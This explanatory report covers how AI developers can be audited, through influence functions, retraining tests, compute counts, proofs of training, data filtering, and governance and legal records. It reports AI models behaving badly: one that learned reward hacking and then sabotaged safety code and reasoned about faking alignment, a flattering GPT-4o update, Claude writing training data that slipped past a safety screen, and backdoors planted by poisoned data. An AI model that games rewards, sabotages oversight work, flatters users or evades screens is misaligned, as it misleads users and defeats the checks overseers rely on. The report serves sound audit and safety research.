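- ∇ is the gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes as each weight changes. The small ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, after *H*⁻¹ has adjusted the second.
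- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, turns the missing example's push into an estimate of how far the weights would move.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and training sets it to the average flattery score of five training answers. If the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the weight is 2. With a loss of ½(θ − *z*)² for an answer with score *z*, the gradient is θ − *z* and *H* is 1. If the fifth answer is removed, the formula gives a change of (2 − 10)/5, or −1.6. The weight actually falls by 2, because the remaining answers average 0.

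Removing a group of examples at once makes the error larger. If two of the five answers score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 4. Removing both high-scoring answers lowers the average by 4, but adding their two estimated effects gives a drop of only 2.4. In this simple case, the formula understates the effect by the share of the data removed, here 40%. The error is negligible for one example in a billion, but it can be large when a whole category of data is suspect.

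The formula makes two further approximations: it extrapolates in a straight line from the current weights, and it assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, though developers usually stop large runs before then. The Hessian is also far too big to compute. For a model with a trillion weights it would have 10²⁴ entries, so researchers use a simplified version. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used such shortcuts to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

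Influence functions also assume that removing one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged, which isn't true in RL. A model trained by RL produces its own practice attempts, so removing an early one changes all the attempts that follow. Influence functions are therefore better suited to pretraining and SFT. Even there, the auditor has to compute a gradient for every candidate example, so they are probably best used to rank a shortlist of suspect examples before an expensive retraining test.

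### Retraining without the suspected cause

Retraining is the strongest test of a suspected cause because the auditor changes that cause directly. Training is partly random, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the suspected cause and several without. Restarting from the last checkpoint before the suspected stage saves most of the compute. Using a smaller model saves more, but the result may not hold for the large one.

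When asking how a model would have behaved without the suspect examples, the auditor also has to decide what, if anything, replaces them. In the Gemini case, dropping the examples and having another teacher answer the same prompts both removed the original answers, but the results differed. One possible reason is that the replacement answers taught the model something that dropping the examples could not. The auditor should therefore state the alternative in the finding, for example that the model would not have blackmailed anyone if a different teacher had answered those prompts.

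*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) used retraining to separate two possible causes of wider misbehaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well by cheating the grader, for instance by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating.

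When the model learned to cheat during training, its scores worsened on every test of misbehaviour, though none of these tests had been part of its training. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When researchers simply asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developer's aims.

The researchers then repeated the training with a short addition to the instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, so cheating by itself can't explain most of it. Learning to cheat in a setting where cheating was wrong seems to have somehow encouraged other kinds of wrongdoing. An auditor who had only compared checkpoints would have seen cheating and sabotage rise together and might well not have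 investigated further.

The researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that such a spread can happen in realistic training but not how often it does. An experiment by Højmark and colleagues on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, suggests something similar. A version trained to hack rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

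A retraining test can also falsely reassure an auditor. After Anthropic's researchers gave their cheating model ordinary chat-based safety training, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common remedies can leave such misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. An auditor should therefore test the retrained model in settings close to the original training as well as in ordinary conversation.

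### Tracing a flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is one of the few cases in which a developer has publicly traced users' complaints back to a training change and a release decision. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal.

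OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It reports that the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The restoration also allowed a comparison between checkpoints. The older model gave more balanced answers in the same product, so the cause was very probably something in the update.

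OpenAI makes such an update by SFT followed by RL with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

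Invented scores show how a new signal can do this.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, main signal only | Total, 60% main and 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The main signal still scores the candid answer higher, but training now rewards the flattering one. With these scores, that happens once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight. A developer could raise the weight part of the way to that point and see little change, then raise it slightly past that point and train the model towards flattery.

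This part of the trace is still a hypothesis. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The update also changed memory and how recent the data was, and OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company attributed the flattery to overtraining on the thumbs data, which is a firmer claim than OpenAI made.

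Retraining the model with and without each of the three changes could settle the question. There are eight possible versions, and training each three times to allow for chance would take 24 runs. OpenAI tests changes individually before combining them, which covers four of the eight versions if the unchanged model counts as one. The other four combine two or more changes, which is where OpenAI thinks the problem arose. Its published account doesn't include a retraining experiment of this kind.

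The last step to trace is the decision to release. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI's user trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that flatters its users should do well in them, and part of the evidence for release was the same kind of feedback the model had just learned to win.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

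Leaving out the thumbs signal might have prevented this particular fault. The missing sycophancy test and the habit of trusting good metrics over testers' concerns could have let through many others, so they fit the definition of a root cause better. OpenAI's remedies mostly address these two problems. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

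### Auditing the plan before the run

A training design audit looks for such problems before training starts. Sharkey and colleagues propose that the auditor examine everything the developer decides in advance, including the algorithms, the order of the training stages, what the model can access during training, and which tests and safety procedures apply. They suggest extra scrutiny for RL and recommend analysing incentives, that is, working out what behaviour a proposed reward would encourage.

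A finding on the GPT-4o update might have read: "The plan adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings, which agreeable answers tend to earn. No test measures flattery, and the user trial relies partly on the same ratings. Training should not start until the developer has added a flattery test at each checkpoint and set a level of flattery at which the run stops." Writing this would have required no special foresight, because OpenAI's staff were already discussing the risk.

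For the most consequential runs, Sharkey and colleagues would also require developers to register beforehand and obtain approval if the runs involved very capable systems with large amounts of effective compute, or systems with extensive affordances. The developer, the auditors and the regulator would each assess the risk, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision. Developers would also publish their overall safety strategy or show it to auditors, because a run that looks reasonable on its own may be part of a bad strategy.

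A regulator could hardly review every post-training run separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, covers 318 of them. The regulator could instead approve a family of runs with stated limits on rewards, tools and computation, and require a new application when the developer wants to exceed a limit.

The obvious objection is that nobody can predict a model's behaviour from a plan. OpenAI's staff knew about every change in the April update and still didn't foresee the result. Anthropic's researchers expected their model to cheat but were surprised when it also engaged in sabotage. If developers can't predict such things about their own models, an auditor reviewing a document under a deadline is unlikely to do better, and approving the plan might give the public unwarranted confidence.

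This is a strong argument against treating approval as a forecast, but an auditor can make useful findings without forecasting. For example, the auditor might notice that a developer plans to delete its checkpoints, has no rule for stopping a run, or is about to train on tasks that reward cheating. These problems would also make any later investigation harder.

Prediction is improving too, at least within a training run. The Beam researchers borrowed from population genetics and found that they could forecast how common a behaviour would become by combining its frequency after SFT with the advantage it has under the reward. They used a related equation for the reward itself:

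d*R*/d*t* = κη σ_R

Here *R* is the average reward, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and σ_R is the spread of scores among attempts at the same task. When all the attempts score alike, training has nothing to select between and the reward stops rising. The researchers estimated the constant from a single run, and the equation's predictions for each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across the 318 runs. The equation therefore explains about 62% of the variation, which is good for such a simple rule but leaves more than a third unexplained.

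These forecasts start from a trained checkpoint, so they can't replace a review of the plan, but they support dividing the approval into steps. An auditor could review the plan first, let the developer run SFT, and then measure the checkpoint before agreeing to RL. In the GPT-4o case, this would have meant generating a few thousand answers, scoring them with the new mix of rewards and checking whether the flattering ones received higher rewards, though someone would still have had to choose to measure flattery.

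## Auditing compute and training data

Before any model exists, an auditor can examine the computation the developer plans to use for training, usually called compute, and the training data. Compute is hard to hide because a large training run requires someone to buy or rent thousands of chips, house them and contract for electricity. Data is easier to hide, since a developer can copy a terabyte of text without outsiders noticing.

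### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020):

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in training. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2*N* operations in total. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

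*C* ≈ 6 × (1.0 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This model exceeds that threshold by 2%, which is within the error of the formula. If the developer had left out slightly more than 2% of the text, the model would be practically the same but fall below the threshold.

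Many models now send each token through only part of the network, so an auditor also has to set *N* to the number of weights used per token, not the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion weights would put the estimate at six times the threshold.

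The auditor can then check the answer against the hardware. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is believable because it is roughly a third of the chip's top speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If the result had exceeded the top speed, at least one of the declared figures would have been wrong. At the report's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining would cost about $5.3 million. When a developer rents its chips, an auditor can look for such a sum in its accounts.

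These traces show how much computing a company did, but not what it was for. At DeepSeek's speed, 10,000 chips could finish the 100-billion-parameter example in about five weeks. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, together they would draw 14 megawatts. That would be conspicuous in an office building, but it is 1.4% of the load at a one-gigawatt data centre. An auditor needs the developer's internal job records to find out which jobs used the power.

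### What the count leaves out

The formula covers one pass through a fixed body of text, which used to account for nearly all training compute. DeepSeek-V3's developers spent only about 5,000 chip-hours on post-training, 0.2% of the total. Seven months later, xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as "pretraining scale". An auditor who applied 6*ND* to Grok 4's pretraining text alone might therefore miss about half the compute. The AI Act's count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

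Even with a complete count of compute, an auditor would know little about how well the developer used it. Sharkey and colleagues mention UL2R, a method of further training that greatly improved a model's performance on many tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. If audits started only when a run reached some large number of operations, auditors would never examine a change like that.

Training on another model's outputs can save even more compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of improving the same open model with 32 billion weights. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its much larger R1 model. The small model's compute count leaves out the compute used to create R1, so an auditor who sees only that count would underestimate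 the model. Auditors should therefore ask which models produced any of the training data.

The training count also excludes the compute used to run the model. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations, so if the 100-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the answer takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. About 500 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run. A user who can pay for longer reasoning or more attempts may get noticeably better results from the same weights, while the compute figure the developer reported to the regulator doesn't change.

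### Equal compute, unequal models

Effective compute corrects for better algorithms:

effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, but the second developer's algorithms need only a third as much compute to reach any given score. Relative to the first developer's algorithms, the second model's effective compute is 3.06 × 10²⁵ operations. Both developers would report the same number of operations to a regulator, though the second model would probably be much more capable.

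A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using an eighth as many. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ operations would then miss the newer model, even though it is equally capable.

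Sharkey and colleagues consider effective compute impractical to regulate because it is hard to measure. Researchers usually infer efficiency from how well models perform, so an auditor can't know how efficient a new algorithm is until someone has trained a model with it. Efficiency can also differ between tasks and between small and large runs. Even two runs with equal effective compute can produce models with different abilities if one developer's data is mostly chemistry and the other's is mostly poetry.

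Sharkey and colleagues suggest two ways to cope with this. A developer could have slightly smaller systems assessed before getting permission to train a larger one, so that no training run goes far beyond the systems auditors have already examined. Auditors could also monitor algorithmic progress inside the companies. They would have the access and technical skill to do so, and fewer conflicting incentives than the developers.

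In 2023, part of the worry was that developers would publish their advances too freely to win prestige and recruit researchers, which would increase the effective compute available to dangerous people. Sharkey and colleagues suggested risk assessments before publication, as in nuclear research. By 2026, secrecy had become the more immediate obstacle for auditors.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

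METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to the monitoring that Sharkey and colleagues proposed. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI doing some of the research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

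The data also included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No outsider could have assembled this data from public releases.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

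| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row is too narrow for most purposes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. The second row therefore better shows how much the answer depends on the method. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it was.

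Unreleased models made a real difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen one jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

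The finding applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal and grade the result. AP (2026) left this limit out of its one-line summary, which said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and wider abilities uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard questions.

### How much of the speed-up is AI

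METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed it. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic named hiring as probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share.

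The 80% figure also needs careful reading, because some of the gain may depend on having both new staff and AI agents, and that part cannot be split between the two.

Employees' own impressions were far more dramatic. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and it doesn't contradict a doubling overall. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged:

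1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.0

Making the first part infinitely fast would raise the result only to 2.2. Any further acceleration would have to come from speeding up the slow part, so an auditor would most like to know what the bottlenecks are. METR examined them, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say where Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. The conclusions did depend on it, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had therefore seen the estimates of algorithmic progress that Sharkey and colleagues wanted auditors to track, but it couldn't publish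 them.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a better reason to redact than avoiding embarrassment, and Sharkey and colleagues had argued for controls on publishing algorithmic advances. But they imagined the auditor passing such findings to a regulator, whereas here the company being assessed decided what anyone else could read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

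Anthropic also withdrew one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. Outsiders can't work out that split from power bills and chip purchases, so they still have to rely on the company's own account.

### The report that said "not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about its own acceleration in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall acceleration above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that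 one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

The public wording was accurate, but it implied a precision that nobody had. When reasonable choices of analysis give answers from 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. The difference mattered only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting that threshold: the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

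In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's 15 July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That conclusion depends partly on the baseline, because METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

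METR had found weaker evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests, that readers of the original report did not have.

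### Three questions about the data

"Auditing the training data" can mean checking what the data contains, where it came from, or whether the model was actually trained on it. A developer can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

In a content audit, auditors look for material that could teach a model something dangerous. They are unlikely to find rare documents by reading a random sample. A collection of 17 trillion tokens contains 17 billion documents if each is 1,000 tokens long. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden fault in models with up to 13 billion weights, regardless of model size. If the collection contained 250 such documents, an auditor who read a million documents at random would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing one. Software therefore has to scan the whole collection, and people can check a sample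 of its decisions.

Auditors tracing the origin of training data check who made each part, how the developer got it and on what terms. Public labels are an unreliable place to start. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets, reported in 2023 that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time and got it wrong over 50%. Origin matters for safety as well as copyright. Engels and Nanda traced some of Gemini's unwanted traits largely to the model that had written its training answers, a connection that a search for bad content could have missed.

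Both audits assume that the developer has handed over the right data. An auditor might examine a clean collection while the developer trains on a different one, or on the clean one plus a few undisclosed files. Ruling this out requires evidence that connects the data to the finished weights.

### A proof of training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to provide that evidence. In outline, it works like this:

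1. The developer commits to the random starting weights in a way that prevents it from choosing them to suit a later story.
2. During training, the developer records the order of the data and the settings, and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor this record, along with the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training on the declared data, and checks that the weights end up nearly where the next checkpoint says they should.
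5. The auditor also tests each checkpoint on the examples that the model supposedly saw just before it. Models temporarily do better on recent examples, so the absence of any improvement suggests that the developer didn't use them.

The final weights also have to match those of the model the developer deploys. Comparing cryptographic hashes, short strings that change if anyone alters the file, is enough to check this.

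Step 4 can only require nearly the same weights, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and tiny differences build up. An attacker can try to exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an earlier scheme of this type was vulnerable to forgeries that did this. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the attacks then known against the earlier scheme, but their experiments used small language models.

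Cost is the other obstacle. Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run. Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats ten of them at random, for 1% of the price. If the developer falsified a share *q* of the stretches, the chance of picking at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

The chance of catching a false stretch is 65% if a tenth of the stretches are false, but only 1% if a single one is. Repeating random stretches is a reasonable defence against a developer who lies about a large part of the data, but a weak one against somebody who adds a few hundred documents, which Souly and colleagues found can be enough. Running the memorisation test in step 5 on every stretch takes less compute, but the test is mainly good at showing that declared data is missing. Undeclared data is harder to find because the auditor doesn't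 know what to test for.

Storing checkpoints also takes a lot of space. A checkpoint from which training can resume needs perhaps ten bytes per weight, so a thousand checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would fill about ten petabytes. Reinforcement learning is even harder to verify, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word of an attempt and then everything after it. The auditor would have to keep the original attempts and check the updates made from them, rather than try to reproduce the attempts.

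For now, an auditor can probably get more from simpler checks, such as comparing the declared number of tokens with the job records, or hashing the dataset before and after the run. These checks catch mistakes and careless lies, but they wouldn't stop a determined developer that controls all the records.

### Does removing dangerous material work?

Sharkey and colleagues suggested removing drug recipes from the training data, as well as cybersecurity material, which could help a system copy itself out of the developer's computers. Researchers have since tested filtering by training models with and without the filtered material.

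In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, they also resisted relearning the material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can download and fine-tune them.

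Filtering the training data didn't stop the models from using dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects a system less if the developer also gives it a search engine, which can retrieve that information.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above guessing shrank by 33%. Filtering did not significantly harm other skills, which is encouraging. But even the unfiltered model did not score far above guessing, so the result is weaker evidence that filtering would keep dangerous knowledge out of a very capable model.

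A false alarm usually matters less in filtering than in an investigation, because nobody has to read each document that the filter removes. But false alarms are more common in subjects close to the filtered one. A filter for pathogens will wrongly remove more pages on vaccines than on football, so an auditor should check that the model is still good at useful related subjects.

### When screened data still does harm

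Filters work better on dangerous facts, which are visible in the text, than on bad tendencies. In a stress test published in October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model. They let Claude practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

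This result weakens the case for treating a model as safe because its developer reports that every training example passed review. It doesn't show that ordinary training data is full of such material, since the researchers asked for it. But developers increasingly use models to write training data, and a model or person who can keep resubmitting to the same screen can learn from each rejection. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the developer rejected before one passed, and keep a second screen that whoever wrote the data has never seen. Training a small model on the data and testing its behaviour is a more direct check, though a small model may not react as a large one would.

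In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) studied backdoors in small models. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. They found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data.

Testing each dataset separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when the datasets are combined. An auditor could train one test model on the poisoned set and see almost no sign of the backdoor, train another on the clean set and see none, and approve both. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that adding good data makes a suspicious batch safer. The auditor has to test a model trained on the final mixture, and test again if the developer changes the mixture, even if only by adding harmless data.

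## Auditing the developer's decisions and the rules that bind them

A developer has to decide which data goes into the final mixture, whether to test the model again after a change, and whether a bad result should delay the release. A governance audit examines these decisions and the rules and incentives behind them. Mökander and colleagues ask the auditor to judge whether the organisation's structures are adequate, create a trail of development decisions, and map who is responsible for what.

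| Task | What the auditor wants to know | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the structures | Can people who see a risk get the work stopped? | Policies, committee minutes, staff interviews, reports from whistleblowers |
| Create a trail of decisions | Who knew what at the time of each decision? | Sign-offs, test reports, change logs, incident logs |
| Map responsibility | Who had the authority to act, and did they know it? | Job descriptions, system permissions, staff interviews |

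None of this evidence is enough alone. A sign-off shows who approved a release but not what they had read. Minutes usually record what a committee agreed and leave out doubts that nobody voiced. Interviews can bring out those doubts, but people forget things and may hold back if their manager knows they are talking to an auditor. Incident logs contain only what staff thought worth reporting. A whistleblower may know about something the company kept out of its records but have seen only part of the decision.

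### A release that somebody could have stopped

Suppose a developer has a policy for models that solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks. The company can't release such a model until the head of safety has approved extra safeguards in writing. The auditor finds these records:

| Day | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Automatic test log | The model solves 27 of 50 tasks, or 54% |
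| Monday afternoon | Automatic test log | An engineer drops four tasks as faulty and reruns the test; the model solves 22 of 46, or 48% |
| Tuesday | Slides for the release committee | The model scored 48% |
| Wednesday | Committee minutes | The committee approves the release, with the head of safety present |
| Thursday | Deployment log | The model goes public |

The auditor works back from the release to the minutes, and from the minutes to the slides. The auditor notices a problem only after comparing the slides with the test log and finding an earlier result.

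The engineer may have had a good reason to drop the four tasks, so the auditor should check whether they were faulty. It would be suspicious if the model had solved all four. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish 54% from 48%. The more serious fault is in the policy, which lets the team that wants to release the model choose which result counts.

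Several people could have changed the outcome. The engineer could have reported both results, and whoever made the slides could have included them. But the policy gave only the head of safety the power to delay the release, and the head of safety apparently saw only the lower figure.

Now suppose the engineer remembers telling the head of safety about the 54% by phone on Tuesday. The head of safety doesn't remember any call, and there is no note of one. If the call took place, the head of safety ignored the policy, and the company may need to replace them. If it didn't, the company needs a better way to get results to the person who can act on them.

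What the missing note tells the auditor depends on how well the company keeps notes. Say the auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the call took place. If staff write up 95% of such calls, the missing note lowers that chance to about 5%:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05

If staff write up only half of their calls, the chance is still 33%. The auditor can estimate that share by picking other calls from the phone records and checking how many have notes. The calculation assumes that nobody deleted the note on purpose, which is a good reason to keep logs that staff can't edit.

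### What the laws require

The auditor in this example could check the release only against the company's own policy. Several laws now add outside standards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a law in Illinois, SB 315, follow much the same model. The EU's AI Act covers more companies. There is also an accord with the White House, but it is not legally binding.

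| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; many duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027 |
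| Illinois: SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework and model reports; have an independent audit every year | In force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
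| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Hire an external auditor and set up internal oversight | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The penalties differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The accord has no penalty, though a company that misses a public deadline may be embarrassed.

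SB 53 is most useful to auditors for the records it makes companies keep. A company that redacts a published safety document has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with legal powers could compare the two versions years later. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To apply that exemption, somebody has to find out what the company knew when it made the statement.

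SB 53 requires less openness about models that a company uses only internally. A company must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to third parties. For internal use, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it had no plans to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SB 53 would not have required a public release report for such a model.

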